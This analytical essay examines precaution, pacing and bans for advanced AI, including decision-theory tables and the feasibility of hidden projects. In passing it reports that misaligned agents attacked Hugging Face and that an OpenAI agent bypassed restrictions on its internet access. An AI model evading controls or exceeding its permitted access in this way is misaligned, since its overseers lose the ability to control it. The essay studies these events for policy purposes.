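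Another candidate for restraint is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. This is close to what Joy feared most in robotics. A rule against it would let engineers keep using AI as an assistant, but assistance and automation differ by degree. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The rule would have to specify what the remaining humans must do, because a person could formally approve every change without understanding it.

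Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski on one point, that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled. They are especially hard to separate in AI, because the same research ability that could help cure diseases could also help build a more dangerous system. A narrow rule can forbid some uses of that ability, but developers cannot easily remove the ability without losing its benefits.

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveys proposals for handling the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for advanced AI. The proposals include measures for society to take, external constraints such as confining a system, and designs meant to make a system safe from within. The social measures range from doing nothing, to regulating research, to giving up the technology. Anthony Berglas, for instance, suggested in 2009 outlawing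 the production of more powerful computer processors.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that relinquishment had the same problems as regulation, but worse, and did not consider it viable. This is plausible politically, because governments accept mild rules more readily than strict ones. It is less convincing about enforcement, because an inspector can more easily check that a data centre is switched off than that its owner is training a system carefully.

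### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The survey includes differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). People would delay a dangerous technology and speed up the technologies that protect against it, rather than try to stop the dangerous one for ever. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive weapons. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines and diagnostics and to delay biological weapons.

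The proposal avoids much of the deferral argument because it assumes that people will probably develop the dangerous technology eventually. A delay of a few years can still be worthwhile if the defence arrives in that time. In *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano added that faster progress today makes little difference to the far future, because physical limits mean growth must eventually level off. The order of inventions, however, could matter permanently if the wrong order led to extinction.

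The danger from AI depends on the gap between when developers can build a dangerous system and when they know how to control it. Suppose they could build one in four years but would need six to learn how to control it, leaving two dangerous years. If governments slowed all AI research to half its speed, those times would become eight and twelve years, and the gap would double to four. If governments slowed only capabilities research, to three-quarters of its speed, and safety research became a fifth faster, developers could build the dangerous system after about 5.3 years and would know how to control it after five.

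A general slowdown can make things worse by delaying safety research too, so restraint has to favour safety research over capabilities research. This is difficult because the two overlap. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which speeds up the race to sell it. Some safety research also needs capable systems to study, so its timing depends partly on when those systems are built.

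### Wood's framework conditions

Wood proposes a policy like this in Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, where he reviews what he calls the Singularity Principles. These would forbid dangerous shortcuts in developing advanced AI, but not advanced AI itself. Some countries would adopt the principles first and impose economic sanctions on others whose projects broke them, until the whole world had joined. Wood thinks countries would accept these conditions more readily than a blanket ban.

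He also doubts that anyone could separate the AI work a ban must stop from the work it could allow. In 2021 four researchers at DeepMind, an AI company, suggested that training by trial, error and reward might be enough to produce general intelligence. Wood calls this a minority view, but if it is right, developers could reach general intelligence just by scaling up existing methods. A safe ban would then have to restrict almost every project that improves today's AI, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that all of them could be halted.

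Wood proposes that developers be required to devote equal effort and resources to safety and capabilities. This would greatly increase safety research, but the rule would govern spending, not results. A company could spend half its budget on safety, learn nothing useful and carry on. It could also relabel ordinary product testing as safety work. Wood partly anticipates this by asking for research on how to recognize when a system is approaching general intelligence and how to change course sharply in time. Those warning signs would have to trigger a halt, which would make his framework work like a conditional moratorium.

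Wood also allows for a ban. If narrow AI and other technologies could deal with cancer and climate change, the world might reasonably decide to do without advanced AI. His case for framework conditions therefore depends on how much narrow AI can achieve, which nobody knows yet.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination, not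 to slow down now.

This is a modest request that people who disagree about the danger can support, much as people can agree to fit brakes without agreeing when to use them. It also helps supporters of a ban, because inspectors would need many of the same tools to verify a halt.

Two months later Amodei asked companies to start slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps:

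1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

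Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the systems of the time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's systems can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

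How much two years of research would help depends on how quickly it reduces the risk. A 20% risk would fall only to about 16% if research cut it by a tenth each year, but to 5% if research halved it each year. Amodei gives no rate, and his argument works only if the rate is closer to halving.

On 30 November, Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and rules for pacing the frontier. Only the last two directly limit speed. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would also block training or deployment above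 certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on compute and leaves the levels for a qualified agency to set.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to less than this. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, and have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that its controls work. An independent committee of the board is to oversee the process.

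Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies chose no common auditor or testing method. Each could therefore pick an evaluator and a test that suited it. Even if all of them complied in good faith, the accord would make development more careful but not slower, unless a company chose to stop after a bad result.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements from both governments in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own and Washington had to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But an investor in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety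 talks* asks whether the two sides have defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before. None of these agreements limits how capable a system either country may build. They are some evidence that the two governments can negotiate about AI, which both pacing and a ban would require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an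 American think tank, told reporters before the meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Whether voluntary restraint holds

Without binding rules, limited restraint depends on companies keeping their promises. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge when competition makes it hard to keep, which is when the pledge would matter. But the change does not show that Anthropic would never pause.

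Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

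These pauses are evidence against the view that no company in a race can stop. However, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped its controls, and precaution is supposed to come before the failure. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume.

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of precaution, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so one company's restraint did not slow the whole industry.

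Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap also limits what a company can do alone without losing its lead. In the same essay, he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If all the American companies paused together, they could use up that lead before gaining the year or two that Amodei wants. Gaining that much time would therefore require China's cooperation or export controls that lengthen the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further.

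Companies will also find it easier to hold back if they can check on one another. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators cannot assure a company's rivals that it has slowed down unless they can see all of its training.

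The US government has already forced companies to hold back AI products for short periods. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. Restricting releases is easier than controlling training, because releases are public and training runs are not. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow down, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but developers could still lose control of a system inside the company.

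Amodei himself says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. The Democrats' new majority in Congress may make a law more likely, but Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico points out. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

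### "You need to stop the car"

Supporters of a ban object that slowing down would only delay a catastrophe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to people driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first understood Amodei to be proposing that they slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading the second essay. He thinks they need to stop the car in either case.

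Anthropic's voluntary version of the speed limit changed his mind. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving later models. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that developers would need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants required by law would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. These totals are upper limits, since researchers could continue with older models while they waited.

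The voluntary wait is therefore far too short by Amodei's own standard, though the legal one might be just long enough. He could reply that uncertainty about the danger can shrink, because developers learn about it by studying the systems they have, and would learn nothing more if they stopped development. This is a good reply if studying existing systems is enough to show where the danger begins. Yudkowsky and Soares, who distrust evidence from weaker systems, deny that it is.

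Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would realize this in time. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If so, Amodei's only objection to a pause is that others might not join. If not, he must think the benefits or the chances of success justify continuing even without pressure from competitors.

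Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Pacing is closer to a moratorium than to a permanent ban. If regulators could block every model above a certain capability until safety had caught up, Amodei's proposed law would work much like the conditional prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025. The two would still differ in where they set the threshold, how strong the proof of safety must be, and whether the public must also agree.

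### A ban by degrees

This similarity worries people on the other side. An agency that may extend a 90-day wait could extend it repeatedly, and a threshold that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. More made a similar complaint about nuclear regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI company Argil, adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

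Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small competitor would not face its costs at first. This answers part of Le Pogam's complaint, but the competitor would face those costs just as it caught up with its larger rivals, under rules they had probably helped to write. Amodei compares the law with the compulsory safety rules for aircraft and medicines. Those industries have survived strict regulation, which shows that a duty to prove safety need not become a ban. But their regulators have well-tested standards of proof, and nobody has yet found one for advanced AI.

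Defenders of pacing have a stronger case on the harms of delay. By the earlier calculation, a six-week delay across the whole industry would be worthwhile for people now alive if it reduced a 20% risk by about 0.07 percentage points. Someone can accept More's point that delay causes deaths and still support a six-week wait. Longer waits would need to reduce the risk more, so each extension could require new evidence that the previous one had helped.

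Legislators could write this into the law by making every restriction expire unless they voted to renew it. Opponents of a ban would then have less reason to fear that a short wait would become permanent. Supporters of a ban would object that training could resume on the expiry date even if nobody had shown it to be safe. Making restrictions expire by default, instead of continue, would shift the burden of proof from the developers to those who want to keep the restrictions.

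## Does the principle give consistent advice when abstaining is also risky?

The precautionary principle can help people decide about advanced AI only if it favours one option over the others. Critics have argued for more than twenty years that its strong versions cannot do this. If forgoing advanced AI is dangerous too, a strong version seems to forbid both building it and forgoing it.

### The charge of paralysis

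The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, calls the principle incoherent and potentially paralysing, because every course of action carries risks. His earlier article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) makes the same argument against a strong version, which would require governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation can create risks of its own, for example by leading people to switch to a more dangerous product. A government would then break the principle whether it regulated, did not regulate or did anything in between.

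Opponents of a regulation can therefore use the principle as easily as its supporters. Cafe Hayek's *Freeman Essay 141* (2018), a review of Sunstein's book, gives the example of drilling for oil in an Alaskan wildlife refuge. Someone who wants to drill can point out that not drilling has some chance, however small, of leading to catastrophe.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook the rest. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, and they trust nature too much. They fear dangers that come to mind easily, pay too little attention to probability, and forget the side effects of regulation. This could explain some of the fear of advanced AI, since most people have seen a film about murderous machines, but nobody can picture the particular patient a future system would have cured. Still, a danger may be real even if a bias explains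 why someone believes in it, and developers who expect to become rich have biases too.

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson argued that if a merely conceivable catastrophe is enough to rule out an activity, a critic can always imagine another catastrophe that might result from giving the activity up. Suppose people should give up fossil fuels because climate change might destroy humanity. Giving them up might also cause an economic collapse, then a nuclear war, then a nuclear winter that kills everyone. Critics of Pascal's wager argued similarly when they imagined a god who punishes people for betting on the wrong god. It is just as easy to imagine a ban on advanced AI leaving humanity defenceless against a plague, or starting a war with a country that refused to obey it.

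### Building and abstaining in numbers

A simple example shows how the objection affects each decision rule. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that building advanced AI is worth 100 if people can control it and −1,000 if they cannot, and that abstaining is worth 0.

| | AI is controllable | AI is not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

Someone following maximin compares the worst outcomes, −1,000 and 0, and abstains. Someone who maximizes expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the chance that people cannot control the AI, building is worth

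100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*

which is above zero when *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The median answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues fall on both sides of this limit, so with these payoffs a change in the wording of the question would reverse the decision. The limit also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it counted as −10,000, people should build only if *p* were below about 1%.

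Minimax regret is a rule that counts missed opportunities as well as losses. An option's regret in a given scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that scenario. People following this rule choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Building an AI they cannot control leaves them 1,000 worse off than abstaining, while abstaining from an AI they could have controlled leaves them only 100 worse off than building it. They should therefore abstain, as under maximin.

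Now add a possible pandemic that only advanced AI could stop, and suppose it would be as bad as losing control of the AI.

| | Controllable, no pandemic | Controllable, pandemic | Not controllable, no pandemic | Not controllable, pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Abstain | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Regret of building | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Regret of abstaining | 100 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |

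Both options can now end at −1,000, so maximin no longer decides between them. Minimax regret now favours building instead of abstaining, because the largest regret is 1,000 for building and 1,100 for abstaining. These results hold however unlikely the pandemic is, since neither rule uses probabilities.

Expected value changes much less. If *r* is the chance of the pandemic, and it does not depend on whether the AI is controllable, people should build when

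*p* < (100 + 1,000*r*)/1,100

A 1% chance of the pandemic raises the limit on *p* only from 9.1% to 10%. A 10% chance raises it to about 18%.

The other two rules also stop favouring abstaining only if the pandemic is extremely bad. Minimax regret switches at −900. Maximin favours abstaining if the pandemic counts as −999 instead of −1,000, and building if it counts as −1,001. It seems wrong for such a large decision to depend on so little, but the real difference between the two disasters may be larger. Past pandemics left survivors who could rebuild, and if the pandemic counted as −500, both rules would favour abstaining. So the objection needs a threat about as bad as losing control of a superintelligence, such as an engineered disease that killed everyone.

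Maximin has a further problem when the precaution might not work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it or fail, or the lake might recover by itself. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, and the death of the lake counts as −12. The worst result of adding it is −17, because the lake may die anyway, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours adding it, since the largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke think minimax regret suits the precautionary principle better, because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

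A ban on advanced AI resembles the chemical because it does some harm and might fail. Suppose the harm is 10 and someone builds an uncontrollable AI anyway. The result is −1,010, which is worse than the worst result of building openly, so maximin favours building even if the ban would almost certainly hold. People who defend a ban by appealing to the worst outcome must therefore either assume that the ban cannot fail or take probabilities into account. Steel adds that the precautionary principle cannot be identical to both maximin and minimax regret, since those two rules often give contradictory advice.

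### Deciding which threats count

Defenders of the principle usually reply that it never applied to every imaginable danger. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) discuss an invented food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, with a one in 10¹⁹ lifetime chance of causing cancer. Critics say the principle would ban it. Sandin and colleagues answer that the principle removes the need for full scientific proof but still requires some evidence. They suggest combining it with a *de minimis* rule, under which regulators ignore risks below a certain probability. Regulators would then only have to judge whether a risk was above the cut-off, which takes less information than estimating it exactly.

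This is a good answer to Manson's invented catastrophes, which have only a story to support them. Gardiner's condition that threats be realistic has the same purpose. People could judge which threats are realistic using the philosopher David Resnik's criteria, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These include whether a hypothesis fits with existing scientific knowledge, whether it is precise, and whether it has precedents or close analogies.

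But a filter helps only if it removes the threats on one side and leaves those on the other. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of a precaution also pass the threshold. If the threshold were one in a thousand, and both losing control of AI and a disaster caused by a ban were more likely than that, the principle would still forbid both building advanced AI and banning it. He also thinks Gardiner's conditions avoid the contradiction by making the decision too easy. When a precaution requires giving up little and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule recommends it. Forgoing advanced AI might require giving up a great deal and might not prevent the catastrophe.

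According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall accuses Sunstein of attacking a straw man. Randall thinks the charge of paralysis rests on two assumptions, that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. This is partly unfair, because Sunstein did require "a certain threshold of scientific plausibility", though a low one. Randall's point about balance is more useful. If one danger is much worse or much better supported than the other, people can guard against it without contradiction, but they have to compare the two to find out.

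Some philosophers would break the tie by appealing to duties instead. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, so causing a catastrophe by building AI might be worse than failing to prevent a pandemic. Steel objects that regulating is also an action, so a government that regulates is responsible for causing any harm that results. The distinction therefore gives a company a reason not to build advanced AI, but it is less useful to a government defending a ban on building it.

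Sandin and colleagues deal more directly with precautions that create new risks, such as a pesticide ban that could lead to crop failure and famine in a poor country. They blame this problem on considering the pesticide in isolation, which would also mislead someone who maximized expected value. They propose applying the precautionary principle to the precautions themselves. This concedes much of what Sunstein wanted, which was for regulators to look at all the risks. It also leaves open what to do when both the activity and the precaution against it fail the principle's test.

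Martin Peterson, one of the paper's co-authors, later became a critic of the principle, claiming in 2006 to have proved that every serious formulation of it contradicts reasonable conditions of rational choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall replied that the proof assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and compare their likelihoods. These assumptions are doubtful for advanced AI, which nobody has built.

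Sunstein accepts some forms of precaution. According to the publisher's description of *Laws of Fear*, he wanted to replace the general principle with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, and to pay close attention to costs and benefits. In later work, including *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he gives maximin qualified support. He sees its appeal when regulators cannot assign probabilities to a catastrophe, but warns of serious problems if removing the worst case would impose high costs, give up very large benefits or create new uncertain risks. A moratorium would fit these limits better than a permanent ban because it only delays the benefits.

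### Steel's two requirements

Steel tries to remove the contradiction with a more exact idea of proportionality. He sets two requirements for any version of the principle, meaning any particular combination of harm, evidence and remedy:

1. Consistency: the version that someone uses to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution.
2. Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the test of consistency, people should prefer the less costly.

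His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, nobody could use the principle to justify the invasion, however frightening the threat.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people choose a version of the principle by deciding what level of safety they want, then picking the lowest standard of evidence they can apply without contradiction. For advanced AI, the aim might be to avoid an existential catastrophe. Mere possibility would be too low a standard, because losing control of AI, an unstoppable pandemic and a nuclear war over the ban are all possible. A stricter standard might require a plausible mechanism and some evidence that part of it has occurred. Loss of control arguably meets that standard, since agents have already escaped their developers' control for a time. Whether the principle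 gives consistent advice then depends on whether the remedies create threats that also meet the standard.

A permanent ban has trouble with either consistency or efficiency, depending on whether it can be repealed. If nobody could ever lift it, the lost benefits might themselves be an existential catastrophe, which would make the ban inconsistent. If people could repeal it, the ban would be consistent on this point but would probably fail on efficiency, because a conditional moratorium might give the same protection and let people have the benefits later. Supporters of a permanent ban could answer that regulators might lift a moratorium by mistake. Guarding against that mistake is an advantage of a ban, and it matters most to people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, doubt that tests on weaker systems can show a superintelligence to be safe.

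A conditional moratorium does better, although the result depends on its design. People whom advanced AI might have saved would die during the wait, but humanity would survive, so these deaths do not count as an existential catastrophe. A nuclear war over enforcement might count. A moratorium enforced through inspections and chip controls could therefore pass, while one enforced through threats of military attack would fail. A moratorium would also fail if it made a catastrophe more likely by leaving the work to reckless outsiders. If slowing development gave the same protection as halting it, slowing down would be the more efficient choice.

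Supporters of unrestricted development can also call it a precaution, against disease or against rivals who might build advanced AI first. They would need a version of the principle that requires building because abstaining might be catastrophic, but that version would also forbid building, which might be catastrophic too. Unrestricted development could pass the test only if the standard of evidence counted the dangers of abstaining but not loss of control. Failing the test does not prove that unrestricted development is wrong, since someone who thinks the risk is far below 9% could still defend it by expected value, though not as a precaution.

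These results depend on defining the harm as an existential catastrophe. If the harm were any serious or irreversible damage, as in the Rio Declaration, the deaths during a moratorium would count, and the moratorium could fail the consistency requirement too. Transhumanists would prefer that definition, since they think the deaths of people now alive deserve more weight. Steel's requirements make people state openly which definition they are using, but don't determine which one they should choose.

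### Objections from AI policy

Some policy analysts think that precaution suits AI badly even if philosophers can make the principle consistent. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that the principle undermines progress in AI. They preferred an "innovation principle", under which governments generally let new technologies go ahead and add safeguards where necessary, because most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. This may well be true of most innovations, and it was a sensible view of the AI products of 2019, but it is a poor reason to build a technology whose feared effects are severe and irreversible.

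*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, argues that the risk categories regulators developed for older AI systems, which analyse large sets of data, do not fit general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT. It recommends rules for particular applications instead. Such rules could work better than a general law for a chatbot that gives medical advice. But, like rules about the market, they would come too late if developers lost control of a system during training. And if regulators cannot sort a model's risks in advance, they face the kind of ignorance the precautionary principle was meant for.

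Critics of this kind assume that precaution is burdensome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel examined cases that people had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation. When they did regulate, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Long delays in responding to real dangers had done more lasting harm. This record supports precaution in general, but a worldwide halt to advanced AI would be a much larger measure than these limited regulations.

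More recent writers have not settled the dispute. Druzin and colleagues (2025) largely avoid the charge of paralysis because they argue for regulation, not a ban. In Bostrom's 2026 comparison with surgery, the worst outcome for people alive today is death whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, so maximin also gives them no reason to prefer either choice. It can give humanity as a whole such a reason only if abstaining does not threaten the species.

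### Whether stagnation is a comparable threat

Abstaining could be dangerous in several ways. A disaster might strike that only advanced AI could have stopped. Progress might slow until societies could no longer solve their problems. Or humanity might survive comfortably forever but never achieve most of what it could have.

Pandemics and asteroid impacts have happened many times, so they are better documented than an AI catastrophe. But the claim that only advanced AI could prevent them lacks support. People have ended or survived every past pandemic without it, and vaccines, better ventilation and narrow AI systems for biology could all reduce the danger of future ones. It is hard to name a past disaster that only advanced AI could have averted. By contrast, observers have seen part of the mechanism by which people could lose control of AI.

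The many precedents for general stagnation suggest that it is reversible. Societies have gone for centuries with little economic growth before growth resumed. A halt to advanced AI would also leave the rest of science and industry free to continue. Stagnation could become permanent if an authority strong enough to enforce a ban forever could also stop anyone from repealing it. That risk deserves attention, but it comes from how a government might enforce a ban, not from the absence of advanced AI.

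Economists account for the difference in reversibility with quasi-option value, an idea the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974). When people are uncertain, expect to learn more and face a choice they could not undo, they should give extra value to options that keep their choices open.

In the first example, suppose the chance of failure is 5%. Building now is worth 45, which is better than never building. If waiting would reveal for certain whether people could control the AI, they would build it only if they could, and waiting would be worth 95. Even if safety researchers could detect only half of the uncontrollable systems, and never rejected a controllable one, waiting would be worth 70, so people should be willing to give up as much as 25 in delayed benefits to learn more first. If they would learn nothing by waiting, it adds no value.

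Chisholm and Clarke warn that inaction can be irreversible too, because if nobody prevents greenhouse gas emissions, the gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Deaths during a moratorium are also irreversible, but humanity could still build advanced AI later.

Waiting a very long time changes the balance. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that only advanced AI could prevent is 0.1% each year. Over ten years the total chance is about 1%, which would raise the limit on *p* from 9.1% to 10%. Over a century it is nearly 10%, and the limit rises to about 18%. Humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a thousand years would be only 37%. Taleb and colleagues used this arithmetic of repeated risks to argue against dangerous technologies, but it applies equally to a permanent ban. Supporters of a ban would have to show that other technologies could keep reducing the yearly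 risk.

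## Could a hidden project build advanced AI under a ban?

Waiting makes advanced AI safer only if nobody builds it in the meantime. The chance that an outsider succeeds, called *q* earlier, depends on what a hidden project would need, how long it would take, and how likely inspectors would be to find it first. People who say that a ban merely defers the decision put *q* close to 1.

### Chips, power and people

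Developers train leading AI systems on specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Analysts usually measure computing capacity in units of the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only a handful of companies can manufacture cutting-edge chips. These companies buy their most advanced machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A hidden project could hardly reproduce this supply chain, so it would have to get its chips from the existing one.

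AI chips use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI estimates that the computers at the largest site in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

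Companies seldom publish how much compute they use for training. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An H100 chip that is busy half the time performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and New Carlisle, one of the largest sites, has enough power for about 800,000 of them. In 100 days they could perform roughly 7 × 10²⁷ operations, about 1,700 times the DeepSeek figure. This is only a rough guide to the largest possible training run, because newer chips do more with the same power and companies rarely give a whole site to one system.

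The work also requires rare skills. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. Counting only technical staff at the leading companies gives thousands, and counting every software engineer gives tens of millions.

### How visible the sites are

Nobody could hide a site like New Carlisle. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and analysts can follow the construction in satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite imagery as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements.

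But analysts find these sites partly because companies announce them, which a hidden project would not do. Epoch AI searches company announcements, news reports and social media as well as satellite images. Sites below 100 MW are also harder to find. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that its database covers 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller ones.

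Intelligence agencies with sales records and a right to inspect would be much better at locating AI chips than a research group working from public sources. But even if governments located 99% of the chips, the missing 1% would have the computing power of about 200,000 H100s. That is twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. The missing chips would have many different owners, and a hidden project would still have to gather enough of them without anyone reporting it.

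### How fast the requirement falls

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute developers need to reach a given capability. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributed the remaining improvement to algorithms and data. Their central estimate of this remaining improvement was a factor of six a year. The estimate is very uncertain, because the three families gave results between 1 (no improvement) and 50.

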